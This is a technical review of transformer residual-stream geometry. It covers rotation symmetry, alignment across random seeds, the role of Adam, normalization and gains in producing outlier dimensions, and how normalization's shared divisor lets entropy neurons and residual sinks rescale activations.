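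It is unsurprising that rotation has some advantage over reordering, since a rotation at width 512 has 130,816 continuous parameters and learned matching tunes them specifically for this test. A barrier of zero means that the models between the two aligned models work as well as the endpoints would suggest, not that the aligned models have equal weights. The language models were far smaller than those in practical use, and a barrier remained between them even after the best alignment.

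### Are models from different seeds rotated copies?

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) makes the stronger claim that independently trained transformers compute the same function in randomly rotated bases. He compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model of width 512, trained with different random seeds. He also trained a toy model with 104,448 parameters to check nested brackets.

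The main test uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each stream vector by a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes which directions to use and their strengths, and its decoder adds them up. McCann trained an autoencoder on one model and applied it to the others. He measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average vector.

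Without correction, explained variance in the Pythia models ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. After a Procrustes rotation fitted to activations, it was between 0.85 and 0.99.

This recovery is less informative than it looks, because good reconstruction may require little more than matching the directions that carry most of the variance. In the toy model, the autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 when reconstructing random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for rotated activations from other seeds.

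A more demanding test is whether the same dictionary directions become active on the same tokens in two models. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of the directions reached a correlation above 0.5, which still leaves much of the difference between the models unexplained.

The weights matched even less well. McCann tried to align the toy models by rotating their streams and reordering their heads and neurons. The worst-matched weight matrix had a mean squared error of 0.26 to 0.30, far above the 0.001 he had set as the threshold for success. When he used one model to predict how much each component mattered in another, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69.

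McCann also fitted a separate rotation at each point in the network, but the exact symmetry allows only one rotation for the whole residual stream. Good fits with different rotations at different depths would therefore not make one model a rotated copy of the other.

His evidence that the rotations are random is mixed. Their distance from the identity averaged 31.99, almost exactly the √(2 · 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation, and their eigenvalues were also spread as expected. But shifting every coordinate by one place would give the same distance and an even spread of eigenvalues. The fitted rotations were about as far from the nearest reordering of the coordinates as random ones are, which rules out simple reordering. Still, a fit can look random because many directions carry too little activity to determine it.

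Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When McCann trained separate autoencoders on different Pythia models, their dictionary directions matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. He attributes this to the decoders having similar directions while the encoders take their input in rotated bases. But the decoder directions lie in the same stream that the encoders take as input, so they should rotate too. Under a random rotation at width 512, even the best match among several thousand directions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. The autoencoders could match this closely if they started from the same random weights and changed little in training, in which case the match would be weak evidence about the language models.

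Sweeney found a poor fit between the residual streams of two larger Qwen models, which is another reason for caution, although those models differ in more than their random seeds. Together, these results support the claim that a rotation can partly match separately trained models, but not the claim that rotation accounts for most of the difference between them.

### Rotations inserted during training

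In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer that multiplied its residual stream by an orthogonal matrix R after the sixth layer. R stayed fixed while the other weights were trained. The model used LayerNorm, had a width of 768, and shared one matrix between embedding and unembedding.

Oskin used dense rotations, which mix all coordinates, and sparse rotations, which turn neighboring pairs by 90 degrees, from (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁), and are therefore signed permutations. He combined both with an extra training loss, computed by decoding the stream at each layer through the final normalization and the unembedding. The loss pushes the decoded vectors from the first six layers to be perpendicular to the final logits, and those from the last six to point in the same direction as the final logits.

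The table shows how many runs produced a usable model and the average results for those runs. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. The last column gives the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions the stream effectively uses, averaged over the first half of the network.

| Training | Usable runs | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity | Effective dimensions |
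|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 19.17 | 24 |
| Extra loss, no rotation | 2 of 8 | 0.161 and 0.237 | 33.0 and 20.6 | 4 and 22 |
| Extra loss, dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 19.30 | 54 |
| Extra loss, sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 19.18 | 30 |

Quality did not depend on which rotation he inserted, as 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same level. This is expected because random initial weights usually have no preferred directions, so networks with different rotations start out statistically equivalent.

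The evidence that a rotation makes training more reliable than ordinary training is weaker. If ordinary training and training with the sparse rotation had the same failure rate, all four failures would fall in the ordinary group by chance about 4% of the time. The two methods also differ in the extra loss, and ordinary training failed unusually often here. Comparing the runs that share the extra loss gives better evidence that the rotation helps under that loss.

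An inserted rotation R can affect a network only if something prevents the weights from absorbing it. Otherwise, the later layers and the unembedding can use the rotated basis, and the network computes the same function as it would without R. Mean-centering doesn't prevent this absorption, because centering the writing matrices makes it unnecessary.

In Oskin's network, the unembedding would have to rotate while the embedding stayed the same, which is impossible because they share one matrix. The extra loss is also an obstacle, because it compares the stream with the same unembedding before and after R. This probably explains why the rotation helped so much under that loss, since R can turn a vector that is perpendicular to the answer toward it.

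Learned gains are an obstacle only if the surrounding matrices can't change. Oskin measured how well a separate scale and shift for each coordinate could undo sparse and dense rotations in a trained model. The remaining relative error was 0.05 for the sparse rotation and 0.34 for the dense one. With RMSNorm, the errors were 0.002 and 0.33. He concludes that the network can absorb only the sparse rotation, but his test holds the matrices fixed. If the matrices that read the normalized activations can change, they can absorb a dense rotation along with the gains.

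He also compared two ordinary models trained from different seeds. After he aligned them by their unembeddings, their middle-layer directions for the same concept were still about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. This is further evidence that no single rotation aligns whole models.

### Which findings survive a rotation

A rotated model makes the same predictions, so rotation is a useful check on claims about the residual stream. For an ordinary pre-norm model, the check involves rotating the weights by a random R after any centering and folding, confirming that the logits haven't changed, and repeating the measurement.

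| Measurement | Effect of rotating the model |
|---|---|
| Length of a stream vector, or angle between two | none |
| Dot product of a stream vector with a row of a reading matrix | none |
| Neuron activations, attention scores and logits | none |
| Variance along each principal component, effective number of dimensions | none |
| Size of a vector's component in a given subspace | none, if the subspace rotates too |
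| Value of coordinate 712, or a list of the ten largest coordinates | changes |
| How unevenly a vector's length is spread over its coordinates | changes |
| Effect of setting one coordinate to zero | changes |
| Error from rounding each coordinate | changes |

Using a steering vector or an autoencoder's dictionary in a separately trained model requires fitting an alignment between the two models and testing its accuracy. McCann's steering experiments applied vectors from one Pythia model to others without rotating them, and this failed. The experiments do not show that rotating the vectors first would fix the problem.

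A result that changes under rotation can still be correct, but it describes the axes in which the model is stored instead of the function it computes. Suppose setting coordinate 712 to zero damages a model's predictions. A good control is to remove random directions that carry the same amount of activity. If they do as much damage, coordinate 712 is not special. If they do much less, the direction matters, and one can describe it without its number, for example by its variance or by the weights that act on it. Measurements in the original basis are still needed to tell whether such directions lie along coordinate axes more often than chance would predict.

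## Whether normalization causes the outlier dimensions of trained models

Trained transformers usually have a few outlier dimensions, coordinates with unusually large values. The evidence suggests that the Adam optimizer causes them, rather than normalization. LayerNorm depends on the axes, which makes it a plausible cause, but the outliers also appear in models whose normalization commutes with every rotation. Normalization does affect how large the outliers become, and learned gains produce further outliers in the normalized vectors.

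### Size and alignment

Elhage and colleagues predicted that large features would spread over many coordinates if the basis were arbitrary. But Tim Dettmers, who works on quantization, had reported that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. His report prompted the 2023 study by Elhage and colleagues.

The size of an outlier dimension and its alignment with a coordinate axis need separate explanations. Its size means that one direction in the residual stream carries far more activity than the rest. Many parts of a transformer could produce such a large vector, but an operation that commutes with rotation cannot explain why the vector lies along an axis.

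Which coordinates become outliers seems to be a matter of chance. *BERT Busters* (2021) found outliers at different positions, and with different signs, in two published copies of BERT-base with the same architecture. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tracked activations inside attention and MLP layers during training. The spikes moved between coordinates from roughly step 400 to step 5,400, and later settled in a small fixed set. A theory of outliers therefore needs to explain why they lie along axes, but not why they appear at one coordinate rather than another.

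### The early case against LayerNorm's parameters

*BERT Busters* (2021) attributed outlier dimensions to LayerNorm's learned gains and biases. The study examined six models of the BERT family, which predict missing words in a text, and looked for coordinates where the gain and the bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. The thresholds were looser for two of the models. BERT-base has two such coordinates out of 768, 308 and 381.

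Setting the gains and biases of these two coordinates to zero in all 12 layers changed only 48 parameters but raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 randomly chosen gains and biases raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, zeroing 48 outlying parameters raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

These results show that the models depend heavily on a few coordinates, but not that the gains and biases made those coordinates large. BERT is a post-norm model, so the normalized vector becomes the residual stream, and zeroing a coordinate's gain and bias deletes that coordinate. This would raise the loss for any coordinate the model relied on, whatever had made it important.

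The gains also fit the explanation poorly. At coordinate 381, the gain is among the ten smallest of the 768 in every layer of BERT-base. At coordinate 308, it is among the smallest in the early layers and the largest in layers 8 to 11. Zeroing the model's 24 largest gains and their biases raised the loss only to 2.74.

*BERT Busters* found a similar effect in the MLP output weights of GPT-2, a pre-norm model in which no gain acts on the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Zeroing the weights for one coordinate raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, and zeroing them for six multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

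The study also included a smaller BERT trained from scratch. Its gains and biases began to move from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, around when the loss began to fall. The paper leaves open whether one caused the other, and why the outliers emerge.

### Kurtosis as a test of the axes

Counting outliers requires a threshold for what is large. To avoid choosing one, Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a single stream vector x with d coordinates, mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

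K(x) = (1/d) · Σ (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

They computed this for many tokens and took the average.

If the axes have no special role, K should be close to 3. Suppose each feature has a random direction. Drawing d independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution and scaling the resulting vector to length 1 gives such a direction, because the distribution of the unscaled vector is the same in every rotated basis. The coordinates of each feature are then approximately Gaussian, and so are those of a sum of features. The kurtosis of a Gaussian is 3.

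The argument doesn't really depend on features, since a random rotation gives any fixed vector a random direction. If we ignore the mean, the expected kurtosis at width d is 3d/(d + 2), which is 2.995 at width 1,280. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to real residual stream vectors, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers because it uses fourth powers. If 1,279 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and one coordinate is 20, K is about 74.

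A value well above 3 therefore shows that the stored axes are statistically unusual. But K would also be 3 if each feature lay exactly along one axis and its strength had a Gaussian distribution, so a value of 3 doesn't show that the features are unaligned with the axes. Elhage and colleagues consider such a distribution unlikely, since they expect most features to be absent most of the time.

The test also does not measure what a coordinate represents. A coordinate can be very large without corresponding to a meaningful property of the text.

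### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. They defined an outlier as any residual stream value with an absolute value above 6, and examined 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded the threshold at least once, and the number grew in later layers. The kurtosis was far above 3.

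They then replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that had a single scalar gain, and retrained the model. This removes the mean subtraction and the per-coordinate gains, so the whole network commutes with rotation. The new model performed as well as the original, and its tails were about as heavy or slightly heavier. Outliers therefore don't require mean subtraction or per-coordinate gains.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion with 130-million-parameter models trained on code. The paper compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and an RMSNorm without learned parameters. Models developed outliers with all three, and kurtosis was highest with the last.

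Another possible cause is rounding. Computers represent numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one loses digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested that a network might therefore benefit from keeping features of very different sizes in separate coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues rotated the weights of the trained scalar-gain model to test whether it relied on the stored axes to protect small features from rounding. If it did, the rotation should have harmed its performance. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation and rose slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between models trained from different random seeds.

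Rounding could still matter during training, where gradients also vary widely in size. So they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

- **Shared rotation.** The model multiplies the stream by the same matrix R whenever a layer reads it, and each layer's output by Rᵀ before adding it to the stream. All layers compute in one basis, while the stream carries information between them in another.
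- **Independent rotations.** Every read and every write has its own random rotation, so no two layers compute in the same basis.

Neither change affects which functions the network can compute, and both models reached essentially the same loss as the original. A transformer therefore doesn't need outliers on its axes to train well.

In both models, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. But in the model with the shared rotation, the same vectors had heavy tails after multiplication by R, just before they entered the MLP's weight matrix. The outliers lay along the axes of the weights rather than the stream's. This is strong evidence that rounding in the stream's additions did not cause them, because the computer performs those additions in the stream's basis.

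With independent rotations, the vectors entering the MLPs had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. Apparently one layer can produce a small effect on its own axes, but large outliers require many layers that share the same axes. This makes sense because a residual stream vector is a sum, and if each layer adds a vector along a different direction, the contributions don't accumulate on any one coordinate.

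### How Adam favors the stored axes

Plain gradient descent does not depend on the axes of the weights. When it trains a scalar-gain model from Gaussian initial weights, every rotated version of a run is equally likely, so the expected kurtosis stays close to 3. Large outliers must therefore come from a training step that does not commute with rotation.

After ruling out the other candidates, Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam. With m and v for its running averages of a weight's gradient and squared gradient, Adam changes the weight by

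−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Each weight has its own divisor, so a weight with small gradients can move as fast as one with large gradients. What counts is how consistent the gradients are.

Suppose one weight's gradient is always 0.01, and another's alternates between 1 and −1. For the first weight, m and √v are both 0.01, so it moves by η at every step. For the second, m is close to 0 and √v is 1, so it hardly moves.

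If the two axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each new weight receives a mixture of the steady and the alternating gradient. Its average gradient is about 0.007, while √v is about 0.71, so it moves by only 0.01η per step. Along the original steady direction, this amounts to 0.014η per step, about 70 times slower than without the rotation. Plain gradient descent would make the same progress in both cases.

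Adam therefore speeds up learning along a direction that lies on a coordinate axis, where its gradient isn't mixed with noisier ones. This is a plausible reason for features to drift toward the axes, but the example has only two weights and doesn't explain why a few coordinates become much larger than the rest.

The position of an outlier varies between models because Adam treats all axes alike. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs does the same to Adam's updates, so which axis ends up with the outlier depends on the initial weights and the training data.

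To study how outliers grow, He et al. wrote the change in kurtosis from one training step as a sum of terms with increasing powers of the learning rate. They found that the terms beyond the leading one account for most of the growth. This fits their observation that lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 produced smaller outliers without slowing training. Their analysis describes when kurtosis rises, but there is still no complete account of how Adam turns ordinary gradients into a few very large coordinates.

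### Training with other optimizers

Later experiments changed the optimizer directly, which gives stronger evidence than elimination. A transformer with 12 million parameters, trained with Adam on simple children's stories, reached an excess kurtosis (K minus 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian) above 100. The same model trained with stochastic gradient descent and momentum stayed near 0. However, the model was tiny, and the second run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the two runs differ in more than their treatment of the axes.

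He et al. compared gradient descent and Adam in an MLP that classifies images, where the two learn about equally fast. Gradient descent again produced smaller outliers. Increasing Adam's ε in their transformers also reduced the outliers. A larger ε makes Adam's divisors more nearly equal, so Adam behaves more like gradient descent.

The most informative comparison by He and colleagues uses SOAP, an optimizer that rotates each weight matrix into a basis computed from earlier gradients, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. SOAP keeps Adam's separate divisors but applies them along different axes. It greatly reduced the outliers and learned slightly faster per step than Adam. The same happened with another optimizer, AdaFactor, when they ran it in a rotated basis. So separate divisors produce large outliers in the stream only when they act along the stored axes.

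Muon takes a different approach. As *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains, this optimizer adapts the step size along the singular directions of a whole matrix. Let M be the running average of the gradient for one weight matrix. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal. Muon approximately replaces M with

UVᵀ

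which gives every singular direction the same step size. If a rotation turns M into RM, then U becomes RU and the update becomes RUVᵀ. Muon therefore commutes with rotation, unlike Adam.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Muon at a larger scale in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Muon is slow on embedding matrices, so their standard Muon setup trains those matrices with Adam.

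| Training | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, scalar gains and embedding projections | 0.04 |

An embedding projection is an extra learned matrix after the embedding or before the unembedding. It mixes the coordinates, so outliers that Adam creates in the embedding vectors don't enter the residual stream on single axes. After training, one can merge the projections with the embedding and unembedding matrices.

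Adam can still explain the outlier dimensions, even though replacing it for most of the weights barely lowered the kurtosis. The embedding vectors are part of the stream at every depth, so training them with Adam is enough to make the axes unequal. The kurtosis fell to 361.35 when the embeddings were trained without Adam, which supports this.

The remaining kurtosis of 361.35 is harder to attribute. These models still had per-coordinate gains, which depend on the axes and could make training depend on them too. The paper's histograms show the inputs to attention and MLP layers. If the kurtosis was measured on normalized inputs, a gain could also raise it directly, without any outlier in the residual stream. Muon with only scalar gains left a kurtosis of 66.69, and Muon with only embedding projections left 703.23, so only the combination of all three removed the outliers.

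The two studies are consistent if axis dependence has several sources. Elhage and colleagues still found outliers when they removed the per-coordinate gains but kept Adam. In Park and colleagues' experiment, which kept the gains, kurtosis was much lower without Adam but still high. Adam and the gains may each be enough to produce some outliers.

The full recipe did not reduce prediction quality. Before quantization, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 11.2, compared with 11.4 for the Adam model. Park and colleagues then used the recipe to train a model on a trillion tokens, and no outliers appeared during training. With weights, activations, and stored keys and values in four bits, this model averaged 35.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5% for a model trained with Adam on the same amount of text.

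Rotating the finished model removes much of Adam's disadvantage. With plain four-bit rounding, the Adam model had a perplexity of 14,475.51 and the outlier-free model 45.92. With QuaRot's rotations, these fell to 16.62 and 14.38. This suggests that the Adam model was hard to round mainly because its large values were aligned with the axes.

There is little evidence yet on outliers in other models trained with Muon. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon and Adam for fine-tuning. The activation kurtosis of the models fine-tuned with Muon was lower on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and equal on two. This is a weak test of where outliers come from, because the starting model may already have them and Sweeney's comparisons suggest that fine-tuning largely preserves the existing basis.

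### How normalization affects the size of outliers

Normalization without per-coordinate gains cannot determine which axes activity concentrates on, but it can still affect how much activity can concentrate there. He et al. trained transformers without the usual normalization before each attention and MLP layer. To keep training stable, their "Outlier Protected" block multiplies each layer's output by a small constant and normalizes the queries and keys instead. At 1.2 billion parameters, a model built with this block matched a pre-norm model's perplexity of 13.9.

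The outliers were much smaller in this design. In models with 7 billion parameters trained on 6 billion tokens, kurtosis averaged more than 600 across the layers of the pre-norm model but stayed below 10 with the new block.

These numbers are not comparable with those of Elhage and colleagues, because He and colleagues define kurtosis differently. They first compute the root mean square sⱼ of each coordinate over all tokens, and then

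K = (mean of sⱼ⁴) / (mean of sⱼ²)²

This equals 1 if all coordinates are equally active and d if a single coordinate carries all the activity.

The table shows this measure, averaged over layers, for models with 125 million parameters. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that SOAP uses the original ε.

| Training setup | Pre-norm with LayerNorm | Outlier Protected block |
|---|---|---|
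| Adam, original settings | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| Without dropout | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| Larger ε | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP in place of Adam | 5.1 | 1.2 |

Both the optimizer and the normalization clearly matter. He and colleagues suggest that extreme outliers come from an interaction between pre-norm layers and optimizers that rescale each weight separately. (Dropout seems to matter too, perhaps because a model that loses random coordinates during training can't rely on just a few.)

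An identity in their paper helps explain the interaction. Scale the stream vectors so that the average squared coordinate is 1, and let Cᵢⱼ be the average over tokens of xᵢxⱼ. Then

d · K + Σ Cᵢⱼ² = average of (x · y)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of different coordinates, and the average on the right runs over all pairs of tokens, with stream vectors x and y.

The right side depends only on dot products between the tokens' vectors, which measure how similar the vectors are, so rotating the stream doesn't change it. On the left, K measures how unevenly activity is distributed over the coordinates, and the other term measures correlations between coordinates. A rotation can change how the total is divided between these two terms.

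If every token had the same stream vector, the right side would be d². At width 768, K could then be anything from 1 to 768, depending on the axes, with a typical value of 3 for random axes. If the vectors were instead spread evenly over all directions, K would be 1 in every basis, and no dimension would be an outlier. So similar stream vectors across tokens make large outliers possible, and the choice of axes determines whether they occur.

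The measurements are consistent with this explanation. In a pre-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the highest kurtosis (over 1,000) also had the most similar tokens (average correlation above 0.8). Kurtosis and token similarity peaked at about the same point in training, and shrinking each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream reduced both. The identity doesn't prove that similar tokens cause outliers, however, because greater similarity could instead raise only the correlations between coordinates. He and colleagues found that the strength of the relationship depends on the optimizer, as one would expect if Adam moves activity onto the axes.

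Other parts of the transformer can also make vectors large. Dong and colleagues point to the softmax in attention and to gated MLPs. A gated MLP multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so its output can grow with the square of its input. Another theory links outliers to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information. But Park and colleagues found attention sinks in their outlier-free model, so sinks alone don't produce outliers.

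### Outliers that appear after the gain

Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, trace many outliers to normalization. Their results don't necessarily contradict those of Elhage and He, because the two concern different vectors. In a pre-norm model, the gain acts on a layer's copy of the stream, and outliers in that copy need not be outliers in the stream.

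The gain in RMSNorm can create or remove an outlier. For example, the stream vector (1, −1, 1, −1) has a root mean square of 1, so normalizing it and applying a gain of (1, 1, 1, 8) gives (1, −1, 1, −8), with an outlier that the stream doesn't have. With a gain of (1, 1, 1, 0.05), the stream vector (1, −1, 1, 20) becomes about (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the outlier disappears.

Raman and colleagues searched Llama models and GPT-2 for coordinates with a high average and little variation between tokens. In the first layer of Llama-13B, normalization sharply increased the number of such coordinates. The gain produced this increase, and the division added none. Replacing the gains at those coordinates with the average gain or with zero removed many of the outliers.

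The division adds no outliers because it multiplies all coordinates of a vector by the same number, which leaves the vector's kurtosis unchanged. Mean-centering doesn't change the kurtosis either, since the formula for kurtosis already subtracts the mean.

The unusual gains still matter to the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing all gains more than four standard deviations from the average raised perplexity from 7.83 to 11.42, while replacing the same number of random gains raised it only to 7.91. But folding the gains into the weight matrices that follow moves the large factors into the weights, which removes the outliers the gains create without changing the model's output. Outliers in the residual stream remain, and spreading them out requires a rotation.

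Raman and colleagues also found massive activations in the residual stream, which are single values above 100 that are at least 1,000 times the median. These first appear in an early MLP. In the second layer of Llama-3.2-3B, a gated MLP multiplied −36.5 by 13.67 to give a neuron an activation of about −499. The output matrix turned this into values of 328 and −303 in two coordinates of the stream. When they replaced the neuron's activation, the largest output fell to 24.

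The multiplication explains why these values are large, but not why they are concentrated in two coordinates. That depends on the output matrix, which could have spread the neuron's contribution over the whole stream instead. No gain is applied between this matrix and the stream, so the alignment with those coordinates must come from the trained weights, which Adam updates.

The skip connections then carry these values through the middle of the network, and the last layers add values of the opposite sign to the same coordinates. In Llama-3.1-8B, an early layer adds −300.5 to coordinate 788 and the last layer adds 299.75.

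In a post-norm model such as BERT, gains and biases can create outliers in the stream directly. But in BERT-base, the largest gain at coordinate 308 is 1.67, in a layer where the average gain is 0.82, so it only about doubles that coordinate relative to the others. A gain of this size can enlarge an existing outlier, but an outlier much more than twice the size of the other coordinates would have to come mainly from the bias or from the vector that the layer normalizes.

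## What the shared divisor does to computation

Even after neighboring weights have absorbed the centering and the gains, a normalization layer still divides by the length of the whole stream vector. If the stream is the sum of an embedding c₀ and the outputs c₁, …, c_k of earlier layers, the next layer receives

N(x) = √d · (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_k) / ‖x‖

All the terms share one divisor, so a change in any of them rescales all the others. For example, x/‖x‖ turns (3, 0) into (1, 0). If a layer adds (0, 4) to the original vector, the normalized result is (0.6, 0.8). The first coordinate falls from 1 to 0.6 although nothing was subtracted from it. Trained models use this effect to control how strongly their components act.

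### The Jacobian of normalization

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix that converts a small change in its input into the resulting change in its output. To find it for x/‖x‖, write u for the direction x/‖x‖. A small change δ alters the length of x by about u·δ, so the new output is

(x + δ) / (‖x‖ + u·δ) ≈ u + (δ − (u·δ)u) / ‖x‖

and the Jacobian is

J = (I − uuᵀ) / ‖x‖

The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of δ along x, and the division scales the rest by 1/‖x‖. For example, x = (3, 4) has length 5. Adding (0.3, 0.4), which points along x, leaves the output at (0.6, 0.8). Adding (−0.4, 0.3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to x, moves the output by about 0.5/5 = 0.1. If x were ten times as long, the same addition would move the output by about 0.01.

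For RMSNorm, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, derive the exact Jacobian with the gain matrix D and the constant ε:

J = D (I − xxᵀ/(d·r²)) / r, with r = √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

With ε in the divisor, a change along x has a small effect before the gain is applied, rather than none. The effect is about ε/r² times that of an equal change perpendicular to x, or one millionth if r is 1 and ε is one millionth. LayerNorm also removes any change along the all-ones direction.

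The division erases the direction of the current stream vector, which varies between tokens. Without a gain, rotating x by R turns J into RJRᵀ, so the erased direction rotates with the vector. A fixed axis can stand out only if many stream vectors lie close to it.

The Jacobian describes small changes. For larger ones, suppose a layer adds a vector z perpendicular to x. The next layer then receives the old content divided by an extra factor of

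√(1 + ‖z‖²/‖x‖²)

The old content shrinks by only 0.5% if z is a tenth as long as x, but by 29% if z is as long as x. A component that writes in a new direction therefore needs a large output to affect the scale much.

### How a growing stream dilutes its parts

Gupta and colleagues found that the residual stream gets longer with depth. How this affects a layer's influence depends on the length of the layer's output relative to the stream. If a layer adds an output a that is perpendicular to the stream x, it turns the stream by an angle whose tangent is ‖a‖/‖x‖. Normalization removes the change in length, so only the turn affects the inputs to later layers.

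Suppose we ignore the embedding, and every layer writes a vector of the same length, perpendicular to everything already in the stream. After k layers, the stream is √k times as long as one layer's output. The second layer turns the stream by 45 degrees, but the 101st turns it by only 5.7 degrees. Later layers therefore have less effect on the inputs of the layers after them. Their direct contributions to the logits don't shrink this way, because the final normalization divides every layer's output by the same number.

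If each output is half as long as the stream it joins, every layer turns the stream by about 27 degrees and lengthens it by 12%. After 20 more layers, an early output reaches the next layer at about a tenth of its former strength, unless later layers write it again.

Normalization divides by the residual stream's length, ‖x‖, so if layer outputs keep a constant length while the stream grows, late layers have less effect. If the outputs grow with the stream, they dilute the contributions of early layers. Measuring the stream's length alone can't distinguish these cases. The factor 1/‖x‖ also scales the gradients that pass back through a layer's normalization, but not those that travel along the skip connection.

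### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

The last normalization allows a model to become less confident without changing its prediction. Write the final stream vector as y + z, where z is perpendicular to y and the unembedding U ignores z, so that Uz = 0. The logits are

√d · Uy / √(‖y‖² + ‖z‖²)

A longer z shrinks all logits toward zero by the same factor. Their order stays the same, but the softmax spreads probability more evenly. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If z doubles the length of the vector, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

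*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that trained models contain neurons that work this way. They are called entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Earlier researchers had noticed them in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 because they have large output weights but hardly favor any token over another. This was puzzling because weight decay, which continually shrinks weights during training, should have reduced weights that do nothing useful.

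To test whether these neurons act through the divisor, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They let LayerNorm compute a new divisor to measure the total effect, and kept the original divisor to measure the direct effect. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it. An analysis that holds the divisor fixed would therefore miss most of these neurons' effect on the loss.

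A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix splits the residual stream into perpendicular directions and measures how strongly each one affects the logits. In GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, this strength drops almost to zero around the 755th direction. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the few directions after that, so they have little direct effect on the logits.

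For other neurons, Stolfo and colleagues computed

ρ = ‖Zw‖ / ‖w‖

where w is the neuron's output vector and Z projects onto the 12 directions that the unembedding reads most weakly. A random vector would have a ρ of about 0.125. The neurons with the highest ρ were also those whose effect depended most on the divisor.

The pattern held in larger GPT-2 and Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 7B, replacing the activations of such neurons with their averages changed the entropy of the predictions but rarely the most likely token. On repeated text, where a model tends to predict confidently that the repetition will continue, entropy neurons raise the entropy. This limits the loss when the prediction is wrong but increases it somewhat when the prediction is right.

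Entropy neurons depend on directions that the unembedding maps close to zero, but not on the choice of coordinate basis. Rotating the model rotates those directions and the neurons' output vectors together, so ρ and both measured effects stay the same.

### Large coordinates that rescale the others

The same mechanism can operate at every normalization layer. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied "residual sinks", coordinates that stay large on most tokens. In Qwen3-Next, coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than the others, though no stream value exceeds 38.5. Qiu and colleagues propose that such coordinates matter mainly because they raise the divisor.

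Suppose that coordinate k accounts for a fraction r of the vector's length, so |x_k| = r‖x‖. After the division, the other coordinates together have length

√d · √(1 − r²)

which is 44% of the full length at r = 0.9 and 14% at r = 0.99. The outlier itself is still large at this point, but a small gain can suppress it. If that gain is λ and all others are 1, the root mean square of the output is

√(1 − r² + λ²r²)

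The gains that Qiu and colleagues found in a 24.6-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. Most were close to 1, but at coordinate 304, where the residual sink was, the gain deviated from 1 in every layer and fell as low as 0.004.

The outlier is useful only if the fraction r varies between tokens. If r were the same for every token, the rescaling would be a constant factor, which the next weight matrix could supply without an outlier.

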